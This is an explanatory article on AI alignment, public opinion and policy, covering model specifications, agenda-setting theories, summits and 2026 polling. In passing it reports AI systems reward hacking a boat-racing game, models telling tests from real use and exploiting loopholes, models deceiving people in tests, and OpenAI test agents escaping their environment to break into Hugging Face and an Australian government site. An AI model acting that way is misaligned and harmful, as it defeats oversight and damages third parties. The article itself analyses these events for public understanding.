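# Public opinion, citizen participation and AI alignment policy

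## What is AI alignment, and why is it a matter for the public?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, its users or society intend. A system that competently pursues something else is misaligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that discussion of the problem grew out of concern about hypothetical future machines, including superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The problem has since become a practical one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Developers also offer AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and one OpenAI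 test in 2026 ended in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

Definitions of AI alignment differ in detail. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Most of the public questions about alignment come from the word "intended", because people have to decide what AI should do and they do not all agree.

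### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and over many attempts shifts towards those that bring in more reward. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the staff assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead found a lagoon where its boat could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. The program never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

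The program outplayed people by the only measure it had, so it was not defective in the ordinary sense. The fault was the gap between that measure and the purpose of a race. OpenAI concluded that people often cannot state exactly what they want from a system, so they use a stand-in that is easy to measure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that a stand-in can be almost right and still lead to disaster once a powerful system pursues it to the limit. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and had his wish granted literally.

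It is easy to imagine fixing the boat's behavior by rewarding it for reaching the finish line, because nobody disputes what a boat race is for. A general assistant that answers questions about medicine, elections and divorce has no such agreed goal, so writing a better score for it would first require some agreement on what a good answer is.

### The technical question and the value question

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind when he wrote the paper, divides alignment into two questions. The technical question is whether developers can make a system reliably pursue a given goal. The boat's failure, which researchers call reward hacking, is a technical problem, as is the harder task of checking the work of systems that may be more capable than the people checking it. The value question is which goal the system should pursue and who has the right to choose it.

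Even with a single user, the value question has several possible answers. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could align with, and the example of an agent that manages one woman's household money shows how much they differ.

- *Instructions*: the agent does what she says. If she says "cut spending", it may cancel her insurance.
- *Expressed intentions*: the agent does what she means. She may still mean something ill-informed, or something that harms another person.
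- *Revealed preferences*: the agent does what her behaviour shows she prefers. If she gambles, it finds money for gambling.
- *Informed preferences*: the agent does what she would want if she were rational and well informed. Somebody must then decide how to correct the preferences she actually shows, and good information does not stop a person from wanting to do harm.
- *Interests*: the agent does what is objectively best for her, perhaps at her neighbour's expense.
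- *Values*: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Gabriel prefers the last of these, with principles that leave room for a person's own direction within limits that protect others. He concedes that it is difficult to choose both the principles and the people who select them. More data will not remove either difficulty, because facts about what people do cannot settle what a system ought to do. A developer could train a system on human conduct and let it infer the values, but would still have to decide whose conduct to include and whether to leave out the cruel and the fanatical.

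Most technical research has set this difficulty aside. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observes that technical discussion concentrates on one person and one agent, which leaves out other people who might object. A literature survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), likewise found that research on the value question is less common and seldom sets out a process that a developer could follow.

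The division into two questions is useful, but the questions overlap. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical question first and then load in whatever values society chooses, as some researchers assume. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. A right that nobody may trade away, whatever the gain to others, is harder to express in that form. If he is right, some choices of method are also partly choices of values, and the public may have fewer options if it gets a say only after the engineering is complete.

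### From alignment to policy

For governments, the technical question of alignment becomes a question about risk. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that keep learning after their release cannot be fully aligned, and that incidents will therefore keep occurring. They compare the task to building a playground, where no design can prevent every fall, so the builder limits the height of the fall and softens the ground. They consider misalignment acceptable when the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and when people can revise their assessment of it. Their case for impossibility rests partly on the argument that no system can match everybody's values if those values conflict. This does not prove that engineers cannot prevent accidents, but it is enough for the policy point, since some risk will remain in either case and somebody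 has to decide how much is tolerable.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in one out of every 10,000 tasks. Engineers can measure that rate and work to lower it. At a million tasks a day, the agent would wrongly delete 100 files, and nobody can determine by measurement whether people should accept that loss, or the same error rate from an agent that renews prescriptions.

A second policy question is who should carry the burden of proof about a model's safety. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test itself. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. When the evidence is this uncertain, which models are released depends heavily on who has to prove what. A rule requiring developers to show that a model is safe will hold back models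 that would be released if regulators had to show danger. So far developers have mostly set the standard themselves. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, and most of these efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

The pace of AI development creates a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Experts can estimate how likely each error is, but they have no special authority to decide which is worse, because that is a judgement about what people stand to lose.

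Alignment already appears in regulatory language. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a passage from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source of losing control over a model. That wording leaves open whose intent and values count.

### How values get into a model

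Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage in a likely way. To make it behave as they want, they then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences. Its predictions become the reward in further training, as the score was in the boat race. Developers also write a model specification, a set of rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution but speaks for himself, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that such a text can instruct the model but matters more for creating and grading training data. Much of that grading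 no longer needs a person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers combine human feedback with feedback from AI systems that judge answers against the written rules.

The public could influence who compares the answers and what guidance they receive, what the specification contains, which instruction prevails when two conflict, and who checks the finished model against the specification. Kolt and colleagues argue that most current methods train models to follow policies that companies write or to satisfy individual users, and that the key decisions are often opaque and lack sufficient public input.

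Such decisions can matter to the public even when they look like minor drafting. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions: the company sets the limits, developers work within them, and users direct the model within what both allow. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI made controlling side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points out that the principle previously stood at the highest level, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. He regrets the change, though he also cites an AI model's assessment that it alters little in practice. Even if the practical effect is small, the revision affects people outside the conversation, because the side effects of an agent's work can fall on someone who never gave it an instruction and has no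 place in the ranking.

More capable models will not make these choices unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even an advanced model could not work out the right conduct from a goal such as "be helpful and safe" alone, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics. The company is also wary of training models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society, because it would then be ruling on morality at a very broad level. It chose instead to have models defer to users within fixed limits, but this is also a moral position because it gives great weight to personal autonomy.

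A good specification does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind the specification and can never cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Public influence over a specification therefore shapes a model's behaviour only as far as technical methods can make the model follow it.

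### Understanding, opinion and input

Discussions of "the public" and AI often confuse three things. Public understanding is what people know, such as why the boat went in circles. Public opinion is what people say they want, usually in reply to a pollster's question. Democratic input is a procedure that lets people's views affect a decision, such as an election, a public consultation that an authority must answer, or a citizens' panel whose recommendations a government has promised to consider.

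Any of the three can exist without the others. A population can understand a risk well and have no means of influencing it, so an information campaign does not amount to participation. A large majority can favour a slower pace in a poll without having weighed the disadvantages, and officials need not act on the result, so a poll is not a mandate. A procedure can give real influence to a few hundred participants while everyone else remains unaware of it.

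Publishing a model specification shows how easily these categories overlap. Carlsmith notes that a public text lets people see what a company is trying to make its model do, tell intended behaviour from faults, and react. This helps public understanding and gives people something specific to form opinions about. OpenAI also invites comments and says it has made many changes in response. This is a form of input, but a democratically weak one, because the company decides which comments to act on.

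People do not have to understand the technology before they have a say in it. Somebody who lives under a flight path can hold a relevant view on night flights without knowing how a jet engine works. She does need to know roughly how loud the aircraft are, how often they will come and what a ban would cost, and a good procedure would give her that information.

### Legitimacy and the people affected

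A legitimate decision gives the people it binds reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Legitimacy differs from correctness, since a court can reach a wrong verdict legitimately. Kolt and colleagues argue that law draws its legitimacy from its origins, ideally a transparent and accountable process under rules that the community recognises. They contrast this with the private corporations that now shape AI. Gabriel reaches a related conclusion from moral philosophy. He argues that because people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, the main task is to find principles they can accept as fair, rather than to search for the one true moral theory.

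Under the all-affected principle, a widely held view of what makes a decision legitimate, the people a decision affects should have a say in making it. The principle has clear appeal for AI because a model can affect more than its users, including job applicants whose letters it ranks, companies whose networks an agent probes, and everyone who would bear the consequences if developers lost control of a very capable system.

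The principle is hard to apply. Taken literally, it gives everyone affected by an American company's model a say over it, whatever country they live in. Gabriel asks whether the interests of future generations and animals should count as well, though neither can take part directly. People are also affected to very different degrees, and "a say" may mean anything from a hearing to a vote. Some political theorists therefore prefer a narrower rule that gives a say only to people whom a decision legally binds. Under that rule, outsiders would have a claim to take part in making AI law but little claim to a say over a company's model specification, which legally binds no one even if it affects many people.

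There are two common reasons for leaving the public out of decisions about alignment. One is that customers already decide, since they can stop using a model whose values they dislike. Carlsmith counts informed choice among AI systems as a benefit of publishing specifications, but this benefits users and does nothing for people affected by a model that others chose. The other reason is expertise. It is a strong reason on technical questions, such as whether a test detects deception, which nobody should settle by a vote. It is much weaker on questions of how much risk to accept or whose values to build in.

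Some delegation is still unavoidable. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges. A society has to give such decision-makers power for them to be useful, which risks decisions that go against the wishes of the people subject to them. Kolt and colleagues would limit this risk by designing AI systems to follow existing law, which has already passed through public institutions. They present this as a minimum and accept that law will often be an incomplete guide. Somebody still has to decide matters on which law gives little guidance, such as how frankly an assistant should speak to a grieving person, or when it should warn a user against a foolish but lawful plan.

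## How did alignment reach public debate and government agendas?

Before governments can decide how much AI risk to accept, the question has to reach their agenda, the short list of matters that officials are seriously considering. Researchers had warned since at least 1960 that machines might pursue the wrong goals, but governments did not hold a summit on the danger until 2023. Two theories of political attention, by John Kingdon and Anthony Downs, help explain the delay and the uneven progress since.

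### Two theories of political attention

Kingdon, an American political scientist, published his theory in 1984. He built on an earlier account of organisations. In that account, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted political activity into three streams.

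- *Problems*: the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Statistics or a dramatic event can push one of them forward.
- *Policies*: the remedies that officials, academics and campaigners develop, often before anybody in power wants them.
- *Politics*: the public mood, changes of government and pressure from organised interests.

An issue reaches the agenda when the three streams come together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, call this often brief opportunity a policy window. An important part in their account goes to "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time and money into connecting their favoured solution to a problem. When a bridge collapses, for example, engineers may already have a plan for yearly inspections, and a new transport minister may want to act. Inspections will begin only if there is both a plan and a minister willing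 to adopt it. Most windows close unused, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that solutions may have to exist in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anybody can work one out.

The economist Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely focus on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. At first only experts worry about the problem. An event then alarms the public, which believes that a solution is within reach. People come to realise what they would have to give up to solve it, their interest declines, and the problem gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest. Institutions founded during the alarm usually outlive it. Gupta (2015) quotes Downs's claim that the public's sense of crisis reflects this cycle of interest and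 boredom more than any change in real conditions. Hogwood (1985) compared the cycle with the activity of American government organisations and found that it peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

Both theories are easy to apply too loosely. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that many researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without defining or measuring its terms. In hindsight, almost any success can look like a meeting of Kingdon's three streams, so his theory is more useful for asking which stream was missing when nothing happened.

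### Early warnings and the letters of 2023

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a fast machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could be the last invention people need to make, provided it let them keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls joining technical work on AI's risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

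These decades match the stage at which only experts worry. Kingdon's policy stream was also nearly empty, because the researchers mainly had open questions, which a minister could not have turned into law.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let the public try the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement, quoted in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should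 be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement.

People who agreed about the danger disagreed about the pause letter because it proposed a specific measure. The May statement was easy to sign because it proposed none, but it also gave governments little to act on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them during a pause.

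Other researchers objected to the attention given to long-term risk. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, notes strong criticism from Timnit Gebru and others. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three camps: people who fear human extinction, accelerationists who want AI developed as fast as possible, and critical scholars such as those at Gebru's research institute. It examines how each camp presents its own version of AI's future as inevitable. Governments that wanted to respond in 2023 therefore had to choose among competing accounts of the problem.

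### From "safety" to "impact"

Governments still responded quickly. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023. China said there that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In November of that year, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

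Later hosts chose broader themes and dropped "safety" from the summits' official names. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, 16 companies still promised to publish safety frameworks, but the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. In Paris, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress".

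Downs's theory would attribute this to governments realising that restraint might lose them investment or a lead over rivals, and Kingdon's to a change in the political stream when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Neither theory accounts well for countries that had never put safety first. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that at a Security Council debate in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called for closing the "AI capacity gap" between rich and poor nations. Yejin Choi, a Stanford researcher, told the same meeting that a technology built by a few leaves "the rest of the world waiting at the door". For governments in that position, a summit only about catastrophe would have left out the question of who benefits from AI.

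Some institutions survived the loss of interest, as Downs would have predicted. The evidence review that began at Bletchley Park kept appearing. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly added two more bodies in August 2025: an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments.

In October 2025, a new statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Supporters included Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Asking for public consent was a change from 2023, when campaigners' letters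 had called on laboratories and governments to act on the public's behalf. No government adopted the ban, and the New Delhi summit four months later kept to its broader theme.

### The incidents and appeals of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei warned in a 38-page essay that superhuman intelligence could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, he compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In early July, the UN held the first of its yearly dialogues in Geneva. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told delegates about tests in which frontier models had deceived people, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

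Later that month OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anybody can download. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had left their test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's internal system. METR, an evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. News followed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian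 government website. According to 444.hu's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government only months later, in a message to a general e-mail address.

About a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate change of pace, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

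The letter's modest request helps explain its long list of signatories, which included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admires the drafting for this reason. Employees could support preparations without agreeing that it was time to act, and "pacing" avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". The letter also does not spell out the threat to human survival. The signatories agreed on little beyond the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some who worried about excessive regulation, and one from Google who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

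Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, though not to stop training them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
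3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the first step, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta kept his distance. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

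On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Amodei asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that, in response, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. According to 444.hu, Kratsios argued that nobody can regulate a technology effectively before understanding it. Bengio took the opposite side of this evidence dilemma, telling the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no member could contain them alone.

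Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the next day. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The US government announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference suggests that the American title refers to advanced AI in general, rather than to AI that surpasses all human abilities, which campaigners had wanted to ban a year earlier. An incident channel is much less than the limits on pace that Amodei wanted, but it gives the two rivals a way to warn each other.

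### "Human control" and the off switch

The vocabulary changed as the issue spread. The Bletchley declaration still contained the word "alignment". The employees wrote in July 2026 about systems that people may be unable to "understand or control", and Hürriyet Daily News reports Xi's view that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Congress the favoured phrase was "kill switch". *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes a senator's bill to require a kill switch that companies, not the government, would operate.

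These phrases are easier to understand than "alignment", and politicians can use them without a glossary. They also cover less.

"Human control" already had a different meaning at the UN. When Guterres listed it among his priorities in 2025, he meant control over the use of force. He repeated the demand in November 2026, telling the Security Council that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. A commander who approves every strike meets that demand even if the system proposing the targets is badly misaligned. Two governments can therefore both endorse human control while one is thinking of weapons and the other of models that escape their developers.

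The word "control" also doesn't cover whose goals a system serves. A model that obeys its developer perfectly is under human control, whatever the developer wants from it. A policy aimed only at loss of control would therefore miss the danger of a few people holding power over AI or using it to impose their views. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ* reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has likewise warned that a handful of people hold almost unlimited power over AI.

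An off switch covers even less, because it only helps once somebody has noticed a failure. Stopping the boat in CoastRunners would have been easy. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July. An off switch would help even less with a model that gives millions of people slightly bad advice, since no single moment would call for a shutdown.

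A 2023 Vox article raised a broader objection, that public debate dealt only with how to control superintelligence, which the article defined as a system smarter than humans, and skipped whether people want it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Vox that power was already so concentrated that the public had no way even to suggest leaving the technology unbuilt. The October 2025 statement reopened this question. By December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

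### Did warnings or events raise the alarm?

One explanation for the sudden rise in 2026 is that journalists and politicians took up warnings from prominent people, including company leaders. Another is that the incidents made the issue visible to everybody.

The timing of the calls to slow down suggests that incidents prompted them more than warnings did. Rival companies endorsed a slower pace only after July, not after earlier warnings such as the 2025 statement or Amodei's January essay. People who changed their position also cited the break-in as a reason. Amodei named it as one of two developments that convinced him, along with the growing use of AI to build AI. Türk's office called it a sign that AI's capabilities were developing faster than its safeguards, according to The Insider.

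The incidents explain other details less well. The employees' statement is based entirely on the prospect of automated research and does not mention the break-in. Its organisers probably began work before OpenAI's disclosure, since the statement appeared only about a week later with more than 1,000 names. Diplomatic activity peaked two months after the attack but within about two weeks of new warnings. dpa-AFX reports that concern intensified after a former Anthropic researcher said in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Guterres was responding to Amodei's proposal when he urged competitors to cooperate.

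The effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate because the public learned much of what it knew about the incidents from the companies, and needed experts to explain why a break-in that hurt nobody was important. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites earlier research finding that elite politics and the news media similarly influence each other. Most likely, the incidents made old warnings credible, and the warnings turned a story about computer security into one about alignment. Testing this properly would require weekly data on news coverage and opinion, ideally from countries where only the warnings or only the incidents received wide coverage.

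Kingdon's theory fits this episode poorly in one respect. He treated the streams as largely independent, with entrepreneurs attaching their solutions to problems that arise elsewhere. In 2026 a few companies caused the incidents, explained what they meant, proposed the remedies and pressed governments to adopt them. There was also no single window. In the same month that the Security Council met and the two presidents agreed to talk, the window in Congress was "essentially shut" before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold.

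Downs's cycle explains the decline after 2023 better than it explains the revival. The summits show that governments were losing interest in safety, but this does not prove that the public was bored with it. His claim that alarm has little to do with real conditions is also hard to defend here, because conditions had changed since early 2023, when chatbots could not have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

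### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people are suspicious of what the companies say because of their part in this debate. Some suspect that the warnings serve as advertising, since a machine that could threaten civilisation must also be worth a great deal of money. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a reading of the September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he takes Amodei at his word. The timing makes the suspicion understandable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development.

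A slower race also benefits whoever is ahead. Alberto notes that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, and he quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei's plan lends that accusation some support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would combine pacing with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and that he argues a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make later limits easier to negotiate.

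Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to an industry's advantage. His word alone cannot settle the matter, but Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, give similar warnings without running an AI company. AP quotes Russell comparing the race to superintelligence, here meaning models that exceed human-level intelligence, to Russian roulette. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, also confirmed that it happened, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. "We were attacked by AI", Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council. Unlike Amodei, he concluded that defenders need freely available models, which are his own company's business.

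AI companies' commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence for their claims. Such evidence exists for the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but there is much less that the companies' preferred response is right. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices push others to adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to set that example, and that its standards remain "woefully inadequate". Irreplaceable, a campaign group that models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, accepts the same warnings but wants all frontier development to stop.

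## What do people know and think about the risk of losing control of AI?

Most Americans think that AI is developing too fast, and about eight in ten want their government to make sure it stays under human control. Universities, news organisations and campaign groups have all found such majorities. They have learned much less about what people understand "losing control" to mean, or whether people would give the same answers if the question mentioned trade-offs. Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

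### The surveys of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

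Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70 percent of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed". In the AP-NORC poll, 70 percent of that group said AI is developing too fast, which is not quite the same as wanting somebody to slow it down.

CBS News and YouGov came closer to asking about a remedy when they surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it completely. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. These wishes are compatible if both countries slow down and the United States keeps its lead, roughly as Amodei proposed that month, but they conflict if only one country slows down.

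In October, 62 percent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 percent thought AI could threaten civilisation. The question wording has changed since then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the break-in at Hugging Face persuaded many more people that AI is a threat.

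General opinion of AI has moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, found that 39 percent think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier but close to the 40 percent found in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in eleven months, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. These increases came before the summer's incidents, so worry about work is a likelier cause than worry about rogue agents.

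The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026, which makes its figures better suited to detecting change. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent of 1,320 adults said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent too much. In the spring, 65 percent had said too little, a difference that chance could explain. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind the attack, so the figures do not reflect any reaction to that finding.

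Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent told The Economist and YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64 percent. The gap more plausibly reflects a difference in samples or wording than a fall in alarm during a summer of break-ins.

### How many people fear for human survival?

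Between a third and nearly three quarters of Americans are concerned about losing control of AI, depending on the question. The highest recent figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second survey with that title, published on 30 September. The lowest is from a Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos survey of more than 2,500 adults, reported in October in iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Government Technology reports the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos result for all adults, and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov figure.

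| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, voters | AI could get out of control and threaten humanity | 62% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, adults | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | They are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
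| Washington Post/ABC/Ipsos, October 2026 | They worry strongly that AI could lead to human extinction | about a third |

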